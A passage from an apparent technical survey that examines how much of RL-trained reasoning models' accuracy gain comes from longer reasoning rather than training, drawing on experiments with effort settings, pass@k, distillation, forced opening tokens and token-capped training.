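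Those extra calls can bring in information that reasoning alone would not supply. If an agent runs a program, sees an error message and fixes the error, the gain comes from the new evidence as well as from the additional thinking. This affects the GPT-6 Astra figures above, because the Intelligence Index includes many agent tasks. Mathematics and science questions answered without tools give a cleaner measure of the effect of longer reasoning.

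Turning reasoning off can make an agent's work longer. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. Ranking "none" as the lowest setting would therefore give the wrong order for total compute.

### Observed length and chosen length

Despite these problems, comparing effort settings is much better than comparing the long and short answers a model happens to write. Models tend to write longer answers to harder problems, so length and accuracy can be negatively correlated even when longer reasoning helps on every problem.

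Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, GPT-5's average output rose from about 4,150 to 19,860 tokens, while its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. The effort setting stayed the same, but the harder puzzles both required more work and produced more failures. It would therefore be wrong to infer from these figures that each doubling of tokens lowers accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

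An invented example shows how the sign reverses. A model attempts equal numbers of easy and hard problems at two settings:

| Problems | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% with 1,000 tokens | 95% with 2,000 tokens |
| Hard | 20% with 8,000 tokens | 40% with 16,000 tokens |

Doubling the tokens raises accuracy by 5 percentage points on easy problems and 20 on hard ones. Pooling all the answers and sorting them by length hides this gain, because harder problems tend to get longer answers. The short answers are right 92.5% of the time and the long ones only 30%. Running the same problems at both settings avoids this error, since difficulty then can't influence which setting a problem gets.

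The difficulty returns if users choose the setting themselves. If they save high effort for their hardest problems, high effort will have the lower success rate in the records.

Berdoz and colleagues conclude from the failures on the hardest puzzles that simply allocating more compute doesn't overcome current models' limitations. Their figures show that models fail on these puzzles despite writing a great deal, but not whether more reasoning would have helped. GPT-5 scored 5.7%, and it might have scored 1% with half the tokens and 15% with twice as many. Testing this would require running the hardest puzzles again at several effort settings.

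## Making an untrained model reason like a trained one

Effort settings can't show how accurate the starting model, before RL training, would be if it reasoned for longer, and adding "Wait" whenever it would otherwise stop may only produce repetition. Researchers have looked for better ways to get useful long reasoning from this model, including giving it a few of the trained model's words and sampling hundreds of attempts at each problem.

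### Borrowing the trained model's choices

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026; not the ByteDance team) compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw pre-trained model with 4 billion parameters, with a copy they had trained with RL, using GRPO. They tested both on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem and a token budget of 8,192. RL training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the average response length doubled from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens.

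They then made the two models write responses together. At each step, both models rank the possible next tokens, given the problem and the response so far. If their first choices agree, the starting model samples the next token as usual, which occasionally produces a different token. If their first choices differ, the trained model's first choice goes into the response.

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.4%. Zhang and colleagues measure such results by a recovery rate:

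recovery rate = (new pass@1 − starting model's pass@1) ÷ (trained model's pass@1 − starting model's pass@1)

Here the procedure recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. On the easier MATH-500 problems, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

The responses also grew to an average of 6,217 tokens, 91% of the way from the starting model's length to the trained model's. The same few choices therefore produced most of the gain in accuracy and most of the extra length.

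An AIME problem about counting the pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation shows how this happens. The starting model never found the answer in 16 attempts. In one joint response, the models counted 51 pairs of one kind and 67 of another, 118 in total. The starting model's first choice for the next token was a new section heading, but the trained model's was "Wait". The models then checked whether the two groups overlapped, with the starting model writing most of the check. They found one pair in both groups and gave the correct answer, 117.

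The word "Wait" helped by leading to the extra tokens, so it makes little sense to divide the credit for this success between them. In this experiment, the length of the reasoning can't be separated from the trained model's choices.

The 90.5% is less surprising than it looks, because the procedure would reproduce the trained model's response exactly if both models always wrote their first choice. Every token would then be either one they agreed on or the trained model's own. Full recovery isn't guaranteed because the starting model samples its tokens, but the result mainly shows that this sampling does little harm. The models' first choices differ only 4% of the time, which is the more informative finding. That is still about 250 choices per response, and finding them requires running the trained model at every step. The joint responses are therefore close to the trained model's long reasoning,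 and they don't show how well the starting model would do at that length on its own.

### How much the opening word contributes

Every joint response to the AIME problems began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this word separately by making the starting model begin with it and write the rest on its own.

| How the response was written | pass@1 |
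|---|---|
| Starting model alone | 10.0% |
| Starting model, opening with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using its own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Starting model, using the trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The opening word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. This figure is rough, because the starting model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and the longer opening "Alright, I" reached only 11.6%. Part of the benefit may also be unrelated to reasoning. In 43% of the joint responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the starting model was about to continue the chat format instead of solving the problem.

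The later choices added another 5.2 points, or 56% of the gain. But Zhang and colleagues warn against treating recovery rates as independent contributions that add up to the whole gain, because the effects may overlap. They measured the later choices only in responses that already began with "Alright", and those choices might help more or less after a different opening. The 35% and 56% add up to about 90.5% because they measured the second effect after adding the first. Training and length likewise add up to the whole gain once someone has chosen which to count first.

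The trained model's most visible habit was writing "Wait", which it did about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the starting model. When Zhang and colleagues forced the starting model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, such as after a formula when it was about to start a new section, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. Under another placement rule, all 282 responses with six or more forced "Wait"s were wrong. Forced continuation can therefore make the starting model look worse at long reasoning than it is, since a badly placed interruption may disrupt a solution that was going well.

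### When two tokens are enough

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found an opening with a much larger effect. They made Olmo-3-7B, a raw pre-trained model, begin its responses with two tokens. The first was a full stop followed by two line breaks, and the second was "Okay". The model's pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for an RL-trained version. The weights did not change, but the average response grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens.

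They found this opening without using any correct answers. They listed 20 openings that the model was fairly likely to write, sampled responses after each one and kept the opening whose responses most often agreed on a final answer. RL training also makes this opening more likely. In their own training run, its probability rose from 14% to 65%. This resembles the parity experiment, in which RL training raised accuracy by making an existing kind of answer more common.

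Longer responses alone don't explain the gain. Some other openings produced responses about twice as long as those after "Okay", but scored lower than using no fixed opening. Wang and colleagues also cut the responses off at a range of token budgets, and "Okay" gave higher accuracy at every budget from 1,000 tokens upward. So "Okay" made the model write more and also improved what it wrote within a given budget.

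Several differences could explain why an opening recovered the whole gain here but only 35% in the AIME experiment. Wang and colleagues allowed 31,744 tokens, nearly four times as many as the AIME experiment, which leaves more room for a long response to finish. An opening can also more easily recover the whole gain from RL training when that gain is small. The starting model matters too, as Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

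Olmo had already learned to reason at length. The last part of its pre-training included reasoning written by other models, and 83% of those examples began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in this data and repeated that part of the training on less text. Opening with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% when they trained on the unedited data. For Olmo, the experiment comes close to filling the missing cell, the starting model's accuracy with longer reasoning. But that accuracy depends heavily on the model's training data before RL, so we can infer little from it about a model that never saw such examples.

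### Favouring likely responses

Another possibility is that RL training just makes a model favour responses that were already likely. Power sampling, which Aayush Karan and Yilun Du proposed in 2025, does this without changing the weights. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the probability of each complete response is proportional to the fourth power of its original probability. If one response was twice as likely as another, it becomes 16 times as likely. There are too many possible responses to list, so the method builds a response in 16 blocks, repeatedly proposing rewrites and tending to keep the more probable version.

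On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RL training across the three pairs of models, but on the AIME it recovered essentially none. With the 4-billion-parameter model, power sampling scored 10.0% on the 2022–2024 AIME problems, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but always choosing the most probable token gave 13.3%.

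Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. This may be because repeated text is very predictable, so a method that favours probable responses can favour loops. The result comes from one setting of the method and a budget of 8,192 tokens, but it suggests that on hard problems RL training does more than make the starting model's likely responses even likelier.

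### Training only the uncertain choices

If RL training matters mainly at a few positions, it may be enough to train the model at those positions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of starting and trained models and found that their first choices of token differed at about 1–4% of positions. Where they differed, the trained model's choice was nearly always among the starting model's five most likely tokens and ranked about second on average. The differences were concentrated where the starting model was uncertain, with its probability spread over several tokens.

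Akgül and colleagues used this pattern to design a cheaper training method:

1. Sample 20 responses to each of 150 problems from the starting model, and keep 50 problems that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.
2. Mark the positions in those responses where the starting model is most uncertain.
3. At the marked positions, make tokens from right answers more likely and tokens from wrong answers less likely.
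4. Everywhere else, penalize changes to the model's probabilities.

The method keeps the starting weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights. On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over six mathematics tests rose from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two publicly released models with full RL training from the same starting point scored 41.0% and 48.5%. The method cost about $5, compared with an estimated $600 and $6,300 for the RL-trained models. With Qwen3-4B, however, it scored 66.0% on MATH-500, below the RL-trained model's 74.6%.

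This is good evidence that a large gain doesn't require an expensive training run. But the method still rewards correct answers and changes what the model computes, so it doesn't show what the starting weights can do with more tokens. The main comparison also covers accuracy and cost but not response length. The tuned model may have begun to reason for longer, as happened in the joint responses with a few borrowed tokens.

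### The dispute over many attempts

A starting model can also use more tokens by attempting a problem again. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared starting and RL-trained models on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. On mathematics problems, both kinds of model had a budget of 16,384 tokens per attempt. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts.

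Yue and colleagues concluded that RL training makes a model find known solutions more reliably but doesn't teach it new ones, and can even make it lose some. In an invented example, a starting model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, so it has a 99% chance of solving each at least once in 256 attempts. Training raises its success rate to 50% on one problem but lowers it to 0.02% on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 25%, while coverage, measured by pass@256, falls from 99% to just over 50%.

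A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes earlier work in which the RL-trained model stayed ahead once a checker had removed lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues had already checked for this by reading the reasoning behind some rare successes. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the starting model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correct chain of thought. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole result, though they checked few of the hardest competition problems by hand.

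The token budget is a more serious problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and its starting model, which already reasoned at length, on the same 1,000 problems at three token budgets.

| Token budget | Truncated, starting model | Truncated, trained model | Does the starting model overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but the evidence is too weak to be sure |
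| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |

At the small budget, many of the starting model's attempts never reached an answer, which hid solutions it could have found with more tokens. Chen Yang then used a budget of 32,000 tokens on 1,060 new competition problems. The starting model overtook both trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, but two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. Most of the smaller models' loss came from 2–3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, on which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. Yue and colleagues' result therefore holds for some models but not in general.

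Other replies report that RL training can add new solutions. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), long ProRL training runs kept increasing the number of problems the model could solve on some difficult tasks, though not on others. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found one kind of agent task on which the trained model scored slightly lower than the untrained model with one attempt but 4 points higher with 64. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable, so the total could fall despite the new solutions.

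Such additions may be rare. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 RL-trained models with starting models that already reasoned at length. On each of four test sets, RL training added at most 2.1 points to pass@1 by solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, after subtracting losses from the reverse case.

In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar, two of the *e3* researchers, offer an explanation centered on length. They agree that RL training mostly makes existing solutions more common when the training budget is below about 8,000 tokens and the problems are narrow. With a larger budget, they argue, a model can learn to string together many rounds of checking and retrying, which the starting model would be very unlikely to do. If they are right, the new solutions come from an interaction between training and length, and experiments with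 short budgets will miss them.

### Why many attempts can't replace one long one

Comparisons of pass@k usually give both models the same number of attempts, not the same number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues measured pass@k for their own pair on the AIME problems. With 128 attempts each, the trained model led by 57.1% to 52.5%, and with 256 they were almost level at about 61.5%. But the trained model's attempts were twice as long. If the average lengths from the earlier test also hold here, matching the totals changes the result:

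| Tokens per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| About 416,000 | 52.5% (128 attempts) | 51.9% (64 attempts) |
| About 832,000 | 61.6% (256 attempts) | 57.1% (128 attempts) |

When the models are compared by total tokens, the starting model catches up when the trained model has made only about 64 attempts, not 256. The starting model doesn't catch up in every pair, though. In the ByteDance run, the final checkpoint stayed ahead at every token total.

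Even when the token counts match, making several separate attempts isn't equivalent to reasoning for longer, because separate attempts can't build on each other. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) show this in *Let Me Think!* with a problem about two separate paths, each a chain of connected points. The model sees all the connections in shuffled order and a starting point at the end of one path, and must decide which of two other endpoints lies on the same path. They treat each step of reasoning as looking up the neighbours of one point.

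If each path has length 100, one chain of thought with 99 lookups always finds the answer. With 49 lookups or fewer, the chance of being right is provably exactly 50%, because the model can't get far enough to connect the ends. A thousand chains of 49 lookups use 49,000 in total, but a majority vote among them is still right only half the time. The proof depends on a simplified picture of what one step can do. But in experiments on a related task, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model also needed many more votes to make up for slightly shorter chains.

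The advantage of one long chain of thought over several separate attempts depends on the task and on how the model comes to write the chain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested a model on tasks that required many steps in order. A chain of thought did far better than a majority vote over short answers, which helped only slightly even when it used as many tokens. But *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found that, with the same number of tokens, separate attempts produced a correct answer at least once on more problems than repeated requests to revise an answer did. Such requests are a crude way to lengthen reasoning, much like inserting "Wait" at fixed places.

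Pass@k also doesn't measure whether a model can pick out the right answer from its attempts. In the two-path problem, ten random guesses would include the right answer 99.9% of the time. The guesser that learned only to recognise right answers has the same pass@8 before and after training, so using pass@8 as the starting model's accuracy with long reasoning would hide the whole 63-point gain.

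## Long reasoning learnt by distillation

A starting model can also learn to reason at length through distillation, by imitating another model's chains of thought, with no RL training of its own. Several well-known reasoning models of 2025 learned this way. If they had learned only to reason longer, their accuracy would be a far better estimate of the starting model's accuracy with long reasoning than the accuracy measured by inserting "Wait" to prolong its reasoning.

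### DeepSeek's distilled models

In distillation, a teacher model writes responses and a student model learns to predict them, much as it learned to predict text in pre-training. At each position the student sees the question and the teacher's response so far. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum over the T tokens of the response:

loss = −[ln P(token 1) + ln P(token 2) + … + ln P(token T)]

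Each P is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. One of those tokens ends the reasoning, so a student whose examples run to 6,000 tokens learns not to stop at 600. Imitation can also teach things that RL training would miss, because a teacher may write things that the student would almost never produce. RL reinforces only what the model writes.

DeepSeek released six distilled students alongside R1 in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, their training data contained about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 involved reasoning. To produce the reasoning examples, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem from an intermediate R1 checkpoint that had already had RL training, and kept only those that were correct and readable. The mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens. The students learnt by imitating this data and had no RL training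 themselves, although DeepSeek expected that RL could improve them substantially.

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%. DeepSeek also gave that student's starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, more than 10,000 steps of direct RL training:

| Test | Direct RL training | Distilled from R1 |
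|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation changes a model's weights as well as the length of its reasoning, so a distilled model needs a third row in the table of accuracies, separate from the starting model and the RL-trained one. Using the student's 72.6% as the starting model's accuracy with long reasoning would give the absurd result that, counting length first, longer reasoning raises accuracy to 72.6% and RL training then lowers it by 25.6 points.

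The comparison also involves RL on both sides. The student learned from solutions found by an RL-trained model with 671 billion parameters, while the directly trained model had to find its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from R1's results that small models can carry out good reasoning strategies but can't discover them through RL training. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that RL training beat distillation on easier mathematics tests, using the same starting models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

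### One thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested how little imitation was enough. Their student model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. They had a Google reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking, answer about 59,000 questions, then chose 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. When choosing most of the 1,000, they removed questions that the student could already answer and favored those with longer reasoning traces (recorded chains of thought). Training the student on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

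Muennighoff and colleagues then lengthened the student's reasoning by budget forcing, adding "Wait" when it tried to stop.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After distillation | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With budget forcing as well | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Only the last step keeps the weights fixed, so only that step measures the effect of length alone. On the AIME, that effect was 6.7 points, or two of the 30 problems, and accuracy had levelled off by the sixth "Wait". Suppressing the end of the reasoning too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The larger gain, 23.3 points, came from the step that changed both weights and length.

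Even with fixed weights, whether longer reasoning raised or lowered accuracy depended on the method of controlling length. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead sampled responses until one was under a set limit, accuracy fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens, probably because selecting responses by length distorted the results.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student model had already learned to reason in pre-training and the 1,000 examples only activated that ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) says more firmly that the result reveals an ability "latent in pretrained weights". If so, distillation might come close to isolating the effect of longer reasoning, because it would add little except the habit of using an existing ability for longer.

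Some evidence supports this. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 training responses reached the right answer, so the student model can't have gained mainly by memorizing correct solutions. When trained on all 59,000 examples, it scored 53.3% on the AIME, only one problem more than when trained on the 1,000.

But the choice of examples mattered a great deal. A random 1,000 from the same pool gave only 36.7%, and the 1,000 with the longest traces also did worse on the AIME than the chosen set. If the examples had only taught the student to write more, the longest ones should have worked at least as well. (With 30 problems, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the longest traces runs from 36.7 points worse to no difference.)

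Activation is also a weaker explanation for smaller models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested many reasoning models under uniform conditions. A 7-billion-parameter version of s1, trained on 1,000 of R1's responses, scored 19.0% on the 2024 AIME, up from 12.3% before distillation. OpenThinker2, which started from a model of the same family and size but was trained on far more traces, scored 53.0%. If 1,000 examples had been enough to activate an existing ability, training on many more should have added little.

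### What the student learns besides length

Training a model on an RL-trained model's responses can pass on nearly all the benefit of RL training without making responses longer. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with an RL-trained version of it. The two models' responses were about the same length, and the RL-trained version used words such as "wait" less often. Kim and colleagues then trained copies of the starting model on up to eight correct responses to each training question, from either the starting model or the RL-trained version.

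| Model | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.6% |
| Starting model, after imitating its own correct responses | 63.4% |
| Starting model, after imitating the RL-trained version | 74.2% |
| RL-trained version | 74.8% |

Imitating the RL-trained version gave the student 11.6 of the 12.2 points that RL training had added, although the student had no RL training of its own and wrote no more than before. A more readable answer format probably doesn't explain this, since the starting model's own correct responses were readable too and imitating them hardly helped. Something about how the RL-trained version solved problems must have carried over. The experiment used small models and only mathematics, but it shows that a student's improvement can't be credited to length just because the student had no RL training.

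Distillation from R1 also changed more than the length of a model's reasoning. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a model distilled from R1 closely matched R1's style and reasoned more flexibly than a model trained directly with RL. The distilled model used far more logical connectives and expressions that sound like a person thinking aloud. Performance was often better when such reasoning was more frequent, but this correlation doesn't show which habits helped.

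A student may also learn mathematics from its teacher. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had a higher pass@k than its starting model at every number of attempts, which RL training had not achieved. They concluded that distillation, unlike RL training, brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate reasoning patterns from knowledge. They sampled 256 responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model to each of 7,500 training questions and kept only the questions it got right at least once. They then trained the model to imitate up to four correct responses to each of these questions from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model. They reasoned that the resulting student could learn new patterns but no new knowledge, since the starting model could already solve every question. They compared it with DeepSeek's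 student of the same size, which had imitated R1's responses to a much wider range of questions.

Kim and colleagues' own student improved from 60% to 68% on MATH-500 with one attempt, but its advantage over the starting model disappeared with many attempts. DeepSeek's student kept its advantage. On the 2025 AIME, it solved 70.0% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the starting model, and another 256 attempts did not improve the starting model's result. Of the 18 MATH-500 questions that the starting model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, Kim and colleagues' student never solved seven, while DeepSeek's never solved two.

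Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation makes new problems solvable only when it brings new knowledge. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because the two students also differed in their teachers, the difficulty of their questions and the number of examples (at most 30,000 for one and about 800,000 for the other). A teacher can also teach a new theorem or technique while solving a problem that the student could already solve another way. The experiment does show that long traces alone aren't enough to produce the gains DeepSeek's student made.

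How much a student gets out of long reasoning also depends on its weights before distillation. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five of R1's students on simple tasks, such as adding up a list of numbers. The chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially as the list grew:

chance of success ≈ floor + (starting value − floor) × exp(−n ÷ ν)

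Here n is the number of items and ν measures how quickly success falls off. For addition, ν rose from about 26 in the 1.5-billion-parameter student to about 364 in the 70-billion-parameter one, so the larger students could handle much longer lists. All the students had imitated R1, and their correct responses to lists of the same size were about equally long. The benefit of a given length of reasoning therefore depends heavily on the weights, even when no student has had RL training.

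### RL training after distillation

A distilled model already reasons at length, so giving it RL training should show what RL adds beyond teaching a model to write more. In 2025, many groups tried this on the smallest model distilled from R1. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the resulting models, averaging ten runs on each AIME exam and three on MATH-500. The table gives some of their scores, along with those of a base mathematics model before and after RL training.

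| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| The same after RL: Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| The same after RL: STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| The same after RL: FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| The same after RL: DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a raw model | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
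| The same after RL: Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR robustly improved the distilled model, because most of the other gains lay within the range of that model's scores from run to run. This is a strict standard, since an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. STILL-3 and FastCuRL may therefore have made real improvements on the 2024 AIME, though their smaller gains on the 2025 problems suggest that some of the improvement was specific to the 2024 test.

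RL training improved the raw model by 15 points on MATH-500 but the distilled one by at most 3. Distillation and RL training may fix many of the same mistakes, leaving fewer for whichever comes second. The distilled model also started at 85%, so it had less room to improve. Similarly, after R1 itself had imitated the 800,000 examples, a final stage of RL training raised its AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. DeepSeek attributes the small gain to the extensive RL training in earlier stages, whose benefits the model had already gained from the examples.

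The two kinds of training also had different effects when models were allowed several attempts. On the 2024 AIME, DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, while the 7-billion-parameter s1 model's lead over its starting model grew from 5.7 points to 13.5. The contrast was weaker on the 2025 problems, where both leads shrank with ten attempts, DeepScaleR's to 2.2 points and s1's to 10.4. Ten attempts are too few to test Kim and colleagues' claim about knowledge, because their student's advantage disappeared only with more attempts.

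Later work has found clearer benefits from RL training after imitation, at least when models get one attempt at each problem. *BudgetThinker* (2025) describes a model trained to keep within a token budget the user chooses. The model first learnt by imitation to interpret markers about the budget, then received RL training. The RL-trained version was more accurate than the imitation-only version at every budget tested. This is direct evidence that RL training can improve accuracy at a fixed budget, although the two versions may have used different amounts of that budget.

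Some of the benefit of RL training may come from models finishing more often, as DeepScaleR did in Chen Yang's test. Shan Yang also found that RL training added few new solutions to models that already reasoned at length. Together, these results suggest that RL training mainly makes a distilled model more reliable.

### Long traces without an RL-trained teacher

R1's students show that a model can reason well at length without RL training of its own. A developer with good traces may not need to do such training. But the students' success doesn't show that RL training was unnecessary, because their traces came from a model that had been through it. Google probably used RL to train s1's teacher as well. In both cases, the student may have learned from its teacher both the habit of writing at length and solution methods that the teacher had found during RL training.

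A cleaner test would use long traces that no RL-trained model had written. People could write them, but DeepSeek notes that human solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that reasoning models learn to do. A program could also write them, as one did in the parity experiments, where the model's long answers were right before any RL training began. This shows that imitation alone can teach a useful long method, at least on a toy task where one simple procedure always works.

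Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, used programs to solve harder puzzles (Countdown, Sudoku and a pattern-completion task) by search, trying one possibility after another and going back when a choice failed. They wrote these searches out as text, varying the number of times the program backtracked, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them before giving it RL training. RL training worked well on the easier puzzles without any backtracking in the examples, but puzzles with more possibilities to search needed examples with more backtracking.

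Long traces can therefore prepare a model for RL training even if no RL-trained model wrote them. Cai and colleagues also found that, on Countdown, models trained on incorrect traces from QwQ-32B performed about as well after RL training as models trained on correct ones. Mixing up the traces of different problems, however, did affect RL training. The examples seem to have taught the models a way of searching, which they can learn from a coherent trace even if its answer is wrong.

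These results suggest that the form of long reasoning matters more than the particular answers in it. But RL training followed the imitation in every case, so the final accuracy reflects both. To isolate imitation, an experimenter could train one copy of a starting model only on search traces and another only with RL, then compare them at the same reasoning length. Even then, the first copy would have learned how to search as well as how to write at greater length.

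### Reasoning traces in pre-training data

A model can also learn from RL-trained models without a chosen teacher, because their writing is on the web. DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3-Base, the raw model from which it built both V3 and R1-Zero, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It didn't deliberately add text written by models, but found that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The mathematics and code in the data also exposed V3-Base to a large amount of worked reasoning. DeepSeek says this exposure enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for RL training to select from.

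Olmo's developers deliberately included other models' reasoning late in pre-training, which is why the opening "Okay" worked so well. Calling such a model "never trained with RL" may be accurate but still misleading, since another model's RL training may have improved some of the text it learned from.

Distillation affects any attempt to divide the gain between RL training and longer reasoning. The more a starting model has been trained on other models' long reasoning, the better it is likely to do when an experimenter makes it reason at length. The measured effect of its own RL training then shrinks, even though earlier RL training made part of the starting model's performance possible. A comparison could therefore find a smaller effect of RL training with a recent starting model than with an older one, even if the training method were the same.

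DeepSeek tried to avoid this problem by repeating its RL training on Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, so its pre-training data can't include responses from o1 or its successors. After about 10,000 steps, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. RL training can therefore produce a substantial gain without any text from earlier reasoning models. The scores don't show how much of that gain came through longer responses, and the pre-training data could still have included shorter chains of thought written by ordinary chat models. To get the same assurance with a newer starting model, an experimenter needs to know what was in its pre-training data, which few developers publish in full.

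## Accuracy curves that cross after training under a token cap

If a starting model already reasons at length, an experimenter can fill in the four-cell table by testing the model and its RL-trained version at the same range of token budgets, without borrowed tokens or imitation. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, JetBrains, November 2026) did this with three small models. RL training made the models much more accurate at small budgets and much less accurate at large ones.

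### Training with a small budget and testing with a large one

Zavidnyi and colleagues used GRPO to train three models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. Each trained for up to 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a set of competition-level mathematics problems, with a fixed cap on response length. A response that reached the cap without an answer received no reward, just like a wrong answer. The caps were 4,000 or 8,000 tokens for Qwen and 1,000 or 2,000 for the other two, far fewer than these models usually use to finish competition problems.

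They then tested the models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. For Qwen, the trained models' scores are averages over three training runs:

| Token budget in the test | Starting model | Trained with a cap of 4,000 | Trained with a cap of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.1% | 35.9% | 24.3% |
| 8,000 | 7.8% | 44.3% | 50.2% |
| 16,000 | 38.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| 32,000 | 65.6% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
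| 64,000 | 78.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% |

The model trained with a cap of 4,000 tokens scored 34.8 points higher than its starting model at 4,000 tokens and 30.2 points lower at 64,000. Their accuracy curves crossed between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The curves crossed in all 18 training runs (three models, two caps and three repeats). With a cap of 1,000, Gemma went from 10.9 points ahead at 1,000 tokens to 24.8 behind at 16,000, and Nemotron went from 23.3 ahead to 25.4 behind. Training on computer-generated puzzles instead of mathematics produced similar losses on the AIME at large token budgets, although Nemotron then led by only 0.6 points at its training cap.

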